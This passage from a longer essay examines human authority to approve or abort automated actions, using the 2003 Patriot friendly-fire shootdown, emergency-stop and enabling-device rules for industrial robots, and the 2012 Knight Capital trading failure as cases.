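On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier when this arrangement failed. The account below combines Hawley's with that of US Central Command, which the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported:

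1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre.
2. A second battery, closer to the fighting, also reported a missile and decided that it was one of the targets.
3. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the missile was real.
4. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
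6. The interceptor destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. Hawley thinks that he either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush what that meant. The effect of his order depended entirely on the mode:

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Patriot can't fire | Patriot waits for approval |
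| Automatic | Patriot can't fire | Patriot fires unless somebody halts it |

In semi-automatic mode, the director's order would have had the effect he intended. In automatic mode, only standby kept the system from firing, so lifting it amounted to approving the launch. In a game tree, his order would be the last step before launch that needed a human. The airline pilots who missed the side effects of a clearance knew they were accepting one, but the director did not know he was approving anything.

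The Washington Post instead reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would mean that somebody knowingly approved it. But Riggs (2004) supports Hawley in *Blue On Blue*, a report for the Dallas television station CBS 11 that relies on unnamed sources. In Riggs's account, an officer ordered the battery to make its launchers operational, which "cocked the gun" and led to an automated launch.

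The accounts also differ about what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley says there was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight, and because there was no ballistic missile, it homed in on the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the two batteries' reports may not have been independent evidence, because the same interference could have affected both radars. In that case, the operators' growing confidence would be an example of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

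### The case for a reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for not aborting the engagement. It held that he had enough evidence after the launch to do so.

This is a reasonable case, because the missile was flying on his order and he could still have prevented the harm. False tracks were also a known problem. Riggs had travelled with the battalion before the invasion and repeatedly seen false missiles on its screens, and one of its officers said he was reporting them to higher command every day. The operators could also call up data showing whether a target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

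According to Riggs's sources, the other F/A-18 also appeared as a missile that night on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. Its officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not shoot it down. Officers could therefore doubt the system despite the pressure to trust it.

### The case against

Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging the director with hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to believe that the system was very reliable. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". It seems unfair to accept this conclusion and then punish an officer for the effects of that training.

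The director also had very little time. According to Riggs, the missiles left before anyone could check the data, and the screens showed the target destroyed a few seconds later. The battery to the south had more time because it was further back. The display showed a missile about to hit the battery that fired, and intelligence officers had predicted attacks with chemical warheads in that area.

A calculation makes the director's position easier to understand. Bertuccelli suggests that failing to stop a missile could cost thousands of lives, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. Suppose the numbers are 1,000 and 10, and let $p$ be the probability that the missile is real. Letting the interceptor fly is better when

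$$1000\,p > 10\,(1-p),$$

which means whenever $p$ is greater than about 1%. Even if the director had been 95% sure that the track was false, he would have had good reason not to abort. The result depends heavily on the 1,000 deaths, which would be far too high for most conventional warheads, but he had been given reason to fear something worse.

The model of preventive ability leads to a similar conclusion. If the only failure that counts is shooting down a friendly aircraft, the director had a known strategy, which was to abort. If letting a real missile through also counts, he had one only if he could tell a friendly aircraft from a missile in a few seconds, and he probably couldn't. He was in a better position before he gave the order, while the launchers were still on standby and he might have asked for the track data. So it would have been more reasonable to criticise him for not knowing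 what his order would do, though the Army had trained him and adopted the confusing arrangement.

Both sides warrant caution. Hawley had been warning about automatic mode for over a decade, so he was likely to see the losses as the Army's fault, although he had also read documents from the inquiries. The board's full reports are classified. Riggs's sources said none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which would make it hard to establish exactly what the director could have seen.

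Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. Those who shot down the Tornado were not punished either. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators had found no negligence. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's loss had no single cause (Caplin, 2004).

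McCarthy's analysis of the Tornado case shows that many other people could have reduced the danger. The battalion headquarters let the battery operate with only one way of identifying friendly aircraft. The air command's approach procedures for Ali Al Salem did not take the Patriot batteries' positions into account. The air base's ground crew tested only one of the IFF modes before take-off. Few of these people could have guaranteed that the Tornado would survive, so most of them would not be counterfactually responsible under the strict definition. But it would be odd to conclude that they bore no responsibility at all.

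### Who may fire now

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without an Air Force controller's specific permission for each engagement. This gave approval authority to someone who could see more of the airspace, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for the controller to give permission in time. In his view, the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

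The Army also replaced the standby arrangement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to an engagement. It has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, but consent is now a separate act rather than a side effect of getting ready. This is a clear improvement, but it moves Patriot back to level 3 on Sharkey's scale, where an operator can still approve the wrong thing.

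The value of the operators' consent depends on their training. Trainees now practise on situations like those of 2003 and learn to check the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that the Army has not made training substantially longer, and that soldiers still change jobs before they become proficient. In a postwar operational test of new Patriot software, friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. The Army Research Laboratory demonstrated a training method based on deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on hard cases under expert instructors. The results were good, and units can now get the extra equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part.

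### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

Directive 3000.09 sets out the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2012 text, as Amoroso and Tamburrini quote it, says weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and have controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators". The Department reissued the directive in 2023 and kept the requirement about human judgment.

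The directive does not require that operators have a right of approval, so a weapon with a veto can comply. Patriot in 2003 would have met much of the requirement on paper, since its operators could approve, veto or abort. The requirement for understandable controls is more useful here, because an order to get ready should not cause a missile to fire. But the controls need only be understandable to trained operators, and the Army's inquiry had found the training inadequate.

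Hawley is sceptical that such rules change much. Air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if a person was at the controls. He argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

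## Emergency stops on machines and collaborative robots

The red emergency stop button is probably the most familiar form of abort authority, and engineers have written detailed standards for it. A Patriot crew can abort an interceptor before it hurts anyone, but the person in danger on a factory floor may be half a metre from a machine that keeps moving for a while after somebody tells it to stop. Engineers therefore don't rely on the button to prevent injuries.

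Emergency stops matter more now that some robots work next to people instead of behind fences. These collaborative robots, or cobots, are lighter than traditional industrial robots and have limited speed and force. Shida (2026), in *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots*, reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main robot standard, drops the term "collaborative robot" and applies the word "collaborative" to the whole application. That seems right, since even a robot with limited speed and force can injure someone if it is holding a knife.

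### Cutting the power or braking first

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways for robots and other machines to stop, called stop categories. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of collaborative robots, explains what each category does to a robot arm.

| Stop category | Power | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Uncontrolled: every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path |
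| 1 | Stays on until the arm is still, then goes off | Controlled: the arm continues along its programmed path to a halt |
| 2 | Stays on | Controlled, and the safety system then checks that the arm stays where it stopped |

A Category 0 stop can be the most dangerous kind, although it sounds the safest. If an arm's joints stop at different times, its hand can swing outside its programmed path into a space where a worker would reasonably feel safe.

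Cutting a machine's power can also release what it is holding. Under the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), designers may have to keep brakes and magnetic chucks running during a stop. A magnetic chuck holds a steel part in place while a tool works on it. If the magnet needs power and the supply is cut, the part comes loose while the grinding wheel is still spinning.

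A category 0 stop has the advantage of not depending on the controller, which may itself be faulty. Universal Robots uses it when a robot exceeds a safety limit or a fault appears in the safety-related part of the control system. A category 1 stop needs a controller that still works well enough to steer the arm to a halt.

ISO tells designers to choose category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop by assessing the risks. It doesn't allow category 2, presumably because that leaves the motors powered, and a later fault could move the arm while someone is leaning over it. The default in ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020) is category 0, with some exceptions, while Universal Robots uses category 1.

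### A person's stop and a sensor's stop

A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action, such as hitting the red button. Under ISO 13850, the button must work at all times and override every other function. The stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

Protective stops are usually triggered by a sensor, such as a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) or a laser scanner that monitors the floor. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, its robots respond with a category 2 stop, so they hold their position under power and can either resume automatically or wait for a reset. ABB's default for protective stops is category 1. One of ABB's protective inputs works only in automatic mode. This suits a sensor on the fence, because a technician teaching the robot its movements may have to stand inside.

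ISO 13850 also requires designers to arrange the emergency stop so that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing it. This rule would have helped several operators in the earlier cases. The dairy worker who doubted his sensor had to weigh ruined milk against lost production, and the Patriot director had to weigh a friendly aircraft against a possible chemical warhead. A worker who sees a robot arm moving towards a colleague shouldn't have to weigh the consequences. An unnecessary stop loses some production time but creates no new danger if the designers have done their job. Pressing the button is therefore a known strategy if there is still time for it to work.

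An emergency stop button may not stop everything in sight. ISO calls for each emergency stop to cover the whole machine, but allows it to cover a smaller section where stopping all the linked machinery would create hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Designers must then make clear which section each button stops. If they don't, a worker can press the nearest button and stop the wrong robot.

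People also press the emergency stop button for convenience, for instance to switch a machine off at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, says the 2025 standards call for a separate "normal stop", partly to reduce this misuse.

### A backup with a lower grade

ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it in place of safeguards such as fences and sensors. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), puts the same rule into law: emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". It exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. A button that does not stop the machine any sooner gives its operator only nominal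 authority to abort.

The 2025 robot standard also expects less reliability from the emergency stop. Engineers grade a safety function by its performance level (PL), a letter that expresses how dependably the control system performs it. PL d is the second-highest grade and PL c is the one below it. A second scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), does the same job with numbers. IBF Solutions lists these defaults from ISO 10218-2:2025:

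| Function | What triggers or sets it | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | A sensor detects someone | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | A person lets go of a switch or clenches it | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | The control system holds the robot to 250 mm/s at most | PL d or SIL 2 |

The previous edition required PL d for all safety functions, so the requirement for emergency stops is now less strict. Designers can choose a higher or lower level than the default if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. Universal Robots certifies both kinds of stop at PL d.

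A lower grade makes sense for the emergency stop because the button is needed only if the other safeguards have failed, and it works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches it in time. If people manage that in half of all emergencies, making the electronics ten times more dependable would prevent almost no additional injuries, whereas the same improvement in a protective stop would reduce the risk every time someone walked into the robot's space.

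The grades also avoid the problem that unreliable buttons cause for the formal definitions of responsibility, because safety engineers ask how often a function may fail, given what depends on it, and never assume that it is guaranteed to work.

### Approval that lasts only while you hold it

Sometimes a technician has to stand inside the fence while the robot moves, for example to teach it a new path. Most of the usual safeguards are then off. The technician carries a teach pendant, a handheld control unit, with a three-position enabling device on it. Some people call this a dead man's switch, and it works as follows:

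1. When the technician isn't pressing the switch, the robot can't move.
2. When she holds it in the middle position, the robot may move.
3. When she squeezes it all the way, the robot stops.

The switch has a third position because some frightened people clench their hands instead of letting go. Shida adds that an electric shock can have the same effect. With a two-position switch, clenching would keep the robot running.

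With a hold-to-run control, a machine moves only while a person keeps the control pressed. The Machinery Regulation requires such controls for operating a machine's hazardous functions with a guard removed and for self-propelled machines that a driver steers on foot.

Both devices require the operator to keep giving approval. Under an ordinary approval right, she approves once, and the action goes ahead even if she then faints, leaves or changes her mind. With an enabling device, approval ends as soon as her grip changes. The robot stands still when nobody is holding the device, whereas an emergency stop leaves it running until someone presses the button. The operator's absence therefore can't leave her unprotected, as it can under a veto right.

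An operator can hold an enabling switch in its middle position while looking at her phone, so holding it doesn't show that she is paying attention. Holding the switch permits the arm to move but doesn't approve any particular movement. If the arm does something she didn't expect, it is still moving with her permission until she reacts.

Sources differ on which robots must have the device. Universal Robots says the 2025 standard requires it on the teach pendants of all robots. Shida, whose employer makes such switches, says it is mandatory for Class II robots, but that makers of Class I robots can omit it if a risk assessment supports that. Class I covers only arms that weigh up to 10 kg, push with at most 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 mm/s, so the disagreement affects few machines.

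The 2025 standard also strictly separates manual and automatic operation. Universal Robots explains that only one source can command the robot at a time, and that a person with the teach pendant can always take back control. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires each position of a mode selector to correspond to a single mode, and a control with several possible effects to display the one it is about to have. The Regulation doesn't apply to weapons, but the Patriot director lacked such a display when his order to get the launchers ready fired a missile.

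### How far the robot travels

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a worker who is standing still. He sees it, decides something is wrong and presses the emergency stop. How far does the arm travel before it stops?

The answer depends on three assumptions, none of which comes from a standard. He takes 1 second to notice the danger and press the button, which is quick and means that the button is within reach. The control system takes another 0.1 seconds to react. The arm then brakes at 2,500 mm/s², as in a category 1 stop. If its speed is $v$, the distance in millimetres is

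$$v \times 1.0 + v \times 0.1 + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 2500}.$$

| | At 250 mm/s (reduced speed) | At 1,500 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| While the worker reacts | 250 mm | 1,500 mm |
| While the control system reacts | 25 mm | 150 mm |
| While the arm brakes | 12.5 mm | 450 mm |
| Total | 287.5 mm | 2,100 mm |

At reduced speed, the arm travels about 30 cm before it stops, and nearly all of that distance comes from the worker's reaction time, so better brakes would hardly help. At six times the speed, the arm travels more than seven times as far, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

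What the stop achieves then depends on how far away the worker was when the danger became visible:

| Result | At 250 mm/s | At 1,500 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before reaching him | More than 287.5 mm away | More than 2,100 mm away |
| The arm hits him after slowing down | 275 to 287.5 mm | 1,650 to 2,100 mm |
| The arm hits him at full speed | Less than 275 mm | Less than 1,650 mm |

If the operator is 1,800 mm from the fast arm when he presses the stop, the arm brakes over the last 150 mm and hits him at about 1,225 mm/s, with a third less energy than if he had not pressed it, so the injury is less severe. If he is 500 mm away, the arm reaches him after a third of a second, long before he can press anything. At the reduced speed of 250 mm/s, the same 500 mm gives him two seconds. He could also step back, since people walk several times faster than that, unless there is a wall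 behind him.

### Where the sensor has to be

Engineers don't leave this to the worker's reactions. They put a sensor far enough from the hazard that the machine stops before anyone can get there. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard numbered ISO 13855, defines the smallest distance that achieves this as the separation distance, $S$. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula for a hazard that moves while people approach from an unknown direction:

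$$S = K \times T + D_{DS} + S_M + Z$$

$K$ is the person's speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for arm movements. $T$ is the time from detection until the machine is safe, including any tolerance. $D_{DS}$ is how far a part of the body can get past the sensor before it responds. $Z$ allows for such things as measurement errors and weakening brakes. $S_M$ is the distance that the hazard itself moves in the meantime:

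$$S_M = v_0 T - \frac{d}{2}\,t_m^2 + \frac{a}{2}\,t_{SRP/CS}^2$$

Here $v_0$ is the robot's speed at detection, $d$ is its deceleration, $t_m$ is the time it spends braking, $a$ is any acceleration before the control system responds, and $t_{SRP/CS}$ is the control system's response time.

In this example, the same arm is already moving at its top speed of 1,500 mm/s, so $a$ is 0, and a laser scanner replaces the worker's eyes. The scanner and control system together take the same 0.1 seconds. $D_{DS}$ is 850 mm, about the reach of an arm, because a scanner near the floor may detect a person's leg when the hand is already well ahead of it. $Z$ is 100 mm, and the example leaves out the tolerance.

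1. Braking from 1,500 mm/s takes 0.6 seconds, so $T = 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$ seconds.
2. The person walks $1600 \times 0.7 = 1{,}120$ mm in that time.
3. The robot moves $1500 \times 0.7 - 1250 \times 0.6^2 = 600$ mm.
4. The separation distance is $1{,}120 + 850 + 600 + 100 = 2{,}670$ mm.

At 250 mm/s, braking takes 0.1 seconds and $T$ is 0.2 seconds. The person walks 320 mm, the robot moves 37.5 mm, and the separation distance is about 1,310 mm. Slowing the robot halves the distance. Slowing it further can't reduce the distance much, because 950 mm of it comes from the person's reach and the allowance for errors.

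ISO doesn't intend the formula for people pressing buttons, but it shows how much more distance would be needed if a person replaced the sensor. For every second that person took to react, the person approaching could walk another 1,600 mm and the fast robot could move another 1,500 mm. A 1-second reaction would raise the separation distance from 2.7 to almost 5.8 metres, and somebody would have to watch the robot constantly.

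Hold-to-run devices need a similar calculation, because an operator can let go of a control and reach into the machine before it stops. Some presses have a button for each hand to keep both hands out of danger. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards* reports that the 2024 edition increased the extra distance for such controls without a cover from 250 to 550 mm.

The formula applies only under the assumptions of ISO 13855, which excludes running, jumping and falling and covers people aged 14 and over. Someone who trips near the robot may approach it faster than 1,600 mm/s, and the calculation does not guarantee their safety.

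### When a stop prevents the injury

An abort right prevents an injury if the operator can stop the machine before it does harm, or while the harm is still too slight to injure anyone. Many cobots rely on the second case. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, and a protective stop follows if the force exceeds the limit. IBF Solutions explains that the 2025 standard sets limits on force and pressure, and distinguishes a body part that the robot pushes aside from one that it clamps, which can't move away. The stop comes after the contact, but the robot is designed so that the contact does little damage. Losses from runaway trading software, such as Knight Capital's in 2012, have no such harmless first stage.

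In other cases, a stop only limits the injury. The arm may already be too close or moving too fast to stop before contact, or it may have trapped someone and keep pressing on them after it stops. ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop not interfere with releasing trapped people, and it allows designers to include a reversing movement.

The worker's responsibility depends on the same distances. If the arm was 500 mm away and moving at 1,500 mm/s, he could not have prevented the blow, however close the button was. At 250 mm/s, he had two seconds to act, and it is at least reasonable to ask why he didn't. A colleague who could have freed him sooner by pressing the button may be responsible for the extra seconds he spent trapped, but not for the contact.

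Someone other than the worker with the emergency stop usually made the decisive choice earlier. The integrator, who combines the robot with its tools and safeguards and installs it, decides where the safety scanner goes and how fast the arm may move. Universal Robots says the integrator, or a customer who does this work without one, is responsible for the risk assessment. The company's robots also let the integrator set a maximum stopping time and stopping distance. Where a fence was possible, the integrator could have ruled out the collision, but a worker who entered the robot's space with only an emergency stop button could not.

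### Supervising machines that drive themselves

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive but keeping the existing rules for stopping machines. A machine needs a normal stop that brings it safely to rest, every workstation needs a stop control, and stopping takes priority over starting. A stop that leaves the power on must also be monitored, so a category 2 stop is acceptable in normal operation.

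The Regulation also has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts and field robots. These machines have a supervisor instead of a driver. She uses a remote link, called the "supervisory function", to receive information and alerts. She may also use it to give the machine orders, but only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. She doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active. The information must give her a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert her to dangers that need her intervention.

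Her authority is mainly an abort right, and the Regulation doesn't rely on it to protect people nearby. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving orders. Depending on the risks, the machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or sensors around it, detect people, animals and obstacles near it, or do both. This division of labour is sensible because a supervisor who looks in occasionally from another building would be far slower than the worker in the example above, who needed only a second.

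Requiring the supervisory function to be active does not ensure that a supervisor is present, because an active link shows only that the equipment is on. An enabling device also makes the machine depend on a continuing condition, but that condition is that a person is holding the device.

The Regulation allows a supervisor to act on a machine remotely only when she can see its movement and working area, directly or through a device, and its protective devices are working. This is a good rule for starting a machine, but read literally it also covers stopping, so a supervisor whose camera fails would not be allowed to stop the machine remotely just when she has most reason to. The drafters probably had remote starting in mind. A manufacturer could follow the wording safely by making the machine stop itself when the supervisor loses her view. The Regulation already requires something similar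 for remote-controlled machinery, which must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

The EU AI Act separately requires a stop button for some AI systems, but a supervisor's responsibility for autonomous machinery depends largely on the alerts she receives. If a driverless forklift hits someone without having warned her, she probably had no reason to intervene, and the manufacturer and whoever set up the site should be questioned instead. If it warned her a minute earlier and she ignored the warning, she could have stopped it in time.

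## Knight Capital in 2012: a loss that grew until someone could stop it

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a New Jersey stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million through its trading software. The loss built up in a long series of small steps, as harm from trading software usually does. Stopping such software is therefore useful at any point, but every second of delay costs money. A robot arm, by contrast, may hit a worker before anyone can press the emergency stop.

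The account below mostly follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### The eighth server

Knight had a program called SMARS that routed orders to the exchanges. It took in a customer's order, called a parent order, and sent out smaller child orders until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. The fault built up over nine years:

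1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
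4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not have a second technician check the work.

On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the flag switched on Power Peg. While processing 212 small customer orders, the router sent millions of child orders, which led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own and would have to buy back. (The press release in which the SEC (2013) announced the settlement gives 4 million as the number of orders, but in the order itself it is the number of trades.)

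### What staff could see and do

The SEC gives no clock times between the market's opening at 9:30 and the end of the faulty trading about 45 minutes later, so this account can only outline the events in between.

| Time | What staff could see | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 to 9:30 | 97 automated emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" | Fixed the eighth server, or kept the router out of the market |
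| From 9:30 | Large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order | Disconnected the router |
| Later, at an unknown time | Orders still going out while the technology team looked for the cause | Disconnected the router (they removed the new code from seven servers) |
| About 10:15 | | Knight stopped sending the orders |

The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Anyone who opened one would have read about a function that Knight had dropped nine years earlier, which is odd but not obviously dangerous. The recipients are therefore hard to blame, and it is more reasonable to ask why Knight sent error messages from a critical system to people who had no duty to read them.

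Senior staff noticed the positions when the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alerts, and at busy times its figures were late and inaccurate. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from.

The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a new fault. Customers' orders still carried the flag, and without the new code it switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

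The team had to find the cause to repair the router, but they needed to know only that something was badly wrong to disconnect it. Knight's staff evidently had some way to stop the orders, since the orders did stop. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and the SEC found that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC doesn't mention any rehearsal of a disconnection either. An employee who disconnected the router would have interrupted customers' trading, with no rule to justify the decision if the alarm proved false.

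### What each minute cost

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages $10.2 million a minute, or about $170,000 a second, so a later abort prevents less of the loss. The table shows how much a stop would have prevented in two cases: the loss grows evenly, or the loss per minute rises steadily from zero. In the second case, the total after $t$ minutes is $460 \times (t/45)^2$ million dollars.

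| Stop after | Even rate: lost | Even rate: prevented | Rising rate: lost | Rising rate: prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10.2m | $449.8m | $0.2m | $459.8m |
| 5 minutes | $51.1m | $408.9m | $5.7m | $454.3m |
| 30 minutes | $306.7m | $153.3m | $204.4m | $255.6m |
| 45 minutes | $460m | $0 | $460m | $0 |

The even rate is a simplification, and the loss probably accelerated. The attempted repair spread the fault to more servers partway through. Knight's own orders also moved prices, so its later trades were probably on worse terms than its early ones. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

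After the orders stopped, Knight still held the unwanted positions, and its final loss depended on the prices at which it could close them. A stop after five minutes would have left it with much smaller positions, but nobody can say exactly how much it would have lost on them.

How the loss grew over time affects how much blame a late stop deserves. If staff could reasonably have disconnected the router no sooner than five minutes in, they could not have prevented the first $51 million of losses under the even-rate assumption, or the first $6 million under the rising-rate assumption.

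The average also gives a rough threshold for how suspicious staff should have been before they acted. Suppose that disconnecting the router would have cost $1 million in lost business. If a runaway fault lost $10.2 million a minute, disconnecting the router would have been better than investigating for another minute when the chance of such a fault was above about 10%. Nobody could be expected to work this out while the positions were growing, but Knight could have done so beforehand and written it down as a rule.

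### Why the firm paid

The SEC charged the firm in its first case under the Market Access Rule, which it had adopted in 2010 for brokers that trade directly on exchanges. The rule requires a broker to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

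Knight paid a $12 million penalty, accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The $2 million limit on the account was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The SEC also thought a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event.

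It makes sense to hold the firm responsible, because the people on duty that morning could not have supplied most of these controls. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, about as much as it lost every 44 seconds, on average, during the August 2012 failure. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

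The order names no individual as a respondent. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 was defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. The order therefore leaves open which manager should have insisted on the missing controls.

The penalty equals about 70 seconds of losses at the average rate, a minor part of what the mistake cost Knight. According to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), the company's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Its rival Getco helped bail it out and later merged with it.

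### Automatic limits and the kill function

A pre-trade limit checks orders before they leave the firm and automatically blocks any that would exceed it. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of $2.5 million a second. Connecting the account's $2 million limit to the router would have stopped the orders in about one second, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped them in about 40 seconds. No one watching a screen could have stopped them as quickly. However, a limit that is too low also blocks legitimate trading.

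The EU's rules on algorithmic trading combine automatic limits with a human power to abort. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) includes these duties for investment firms:

| Duty | Who acts | If staff do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages | Software | Orders outside the limits don't reach the market |
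| A cap on how many times an algorithm may repeat a trade | Software | The system switches off and stays off |
| Real-time alerts within five seconds of an event | Software warns, staff respond | Trading continues |
| Kill functionality | Staff | Trading continues |

Kill functionality lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. According to *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, a firm may use a mixture of procedures and switches instead of a single button, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

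The kill function alone would have been of limited use to Knight. It cancels waiting orders, but Knight's problem was the trades it had already made and the new orders its router kept sending. To deal with a problem like the router, the Regulation separately requires firms to have arrangements to shut down a trading algorithm without disrupting the market. Firms must also test their arrangements every year and have a policy on when to use the kill function, guidance that Knight lacked.

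The cap on repeated trades fits Knight's fault best. It ends an algorithm's standing permission to trade after a set number of repetitions, and a designated employee must then switch the system back on. Trading therefore stops without anyone intervening, just as a robot stops when a technician lets go of its enabling switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) adds another layer of protection by requiring exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second.

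### Whether people stop in time

Automatic limits work only if people leave them on. On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs mistakenly sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges. The bank had circuit breakers to shut off outgoing orders when the message rate became too high. According to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), an employee who monitored the trading systems lifted the circuit breakers, believing he had the authority, and nobody objected. The SEC found that the staff involved did not fully understand the bank's policies on them.

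Goldman tried to abort. It stopped creating the orders before the market opened and began to cancel those it had sent, the legal news site JD Supra reports, but about 1.5 million options contracts still traded within minutes of the opening. The bank faced a possible loss of $500 million, but the cancellation or repricing of erroneous trades, which no firm can count on, reduced the loss to about $38 million.

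Citigroup's London trading business made a larger mistake on 2 May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the times:

1. At 08:48 the team that monitored the firm's own algorithmic trades handed its duties to another desk because of staff leave.
2. At 08:56 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the wrong field and created a sale of $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 at a time. The trader overrode all the warnings that the system allowed traders to override, then clicked OK on a message that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion.
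3. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion in all. An algorithm began to sell the other $189 billion in small portions meant to last all day, and further controls suspended $163 billion of that.
4. At 09:10 the trader cancelled everything that was left. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.
5. At 09:31 a second monitoring team emailed the desk that was covering for the first one.

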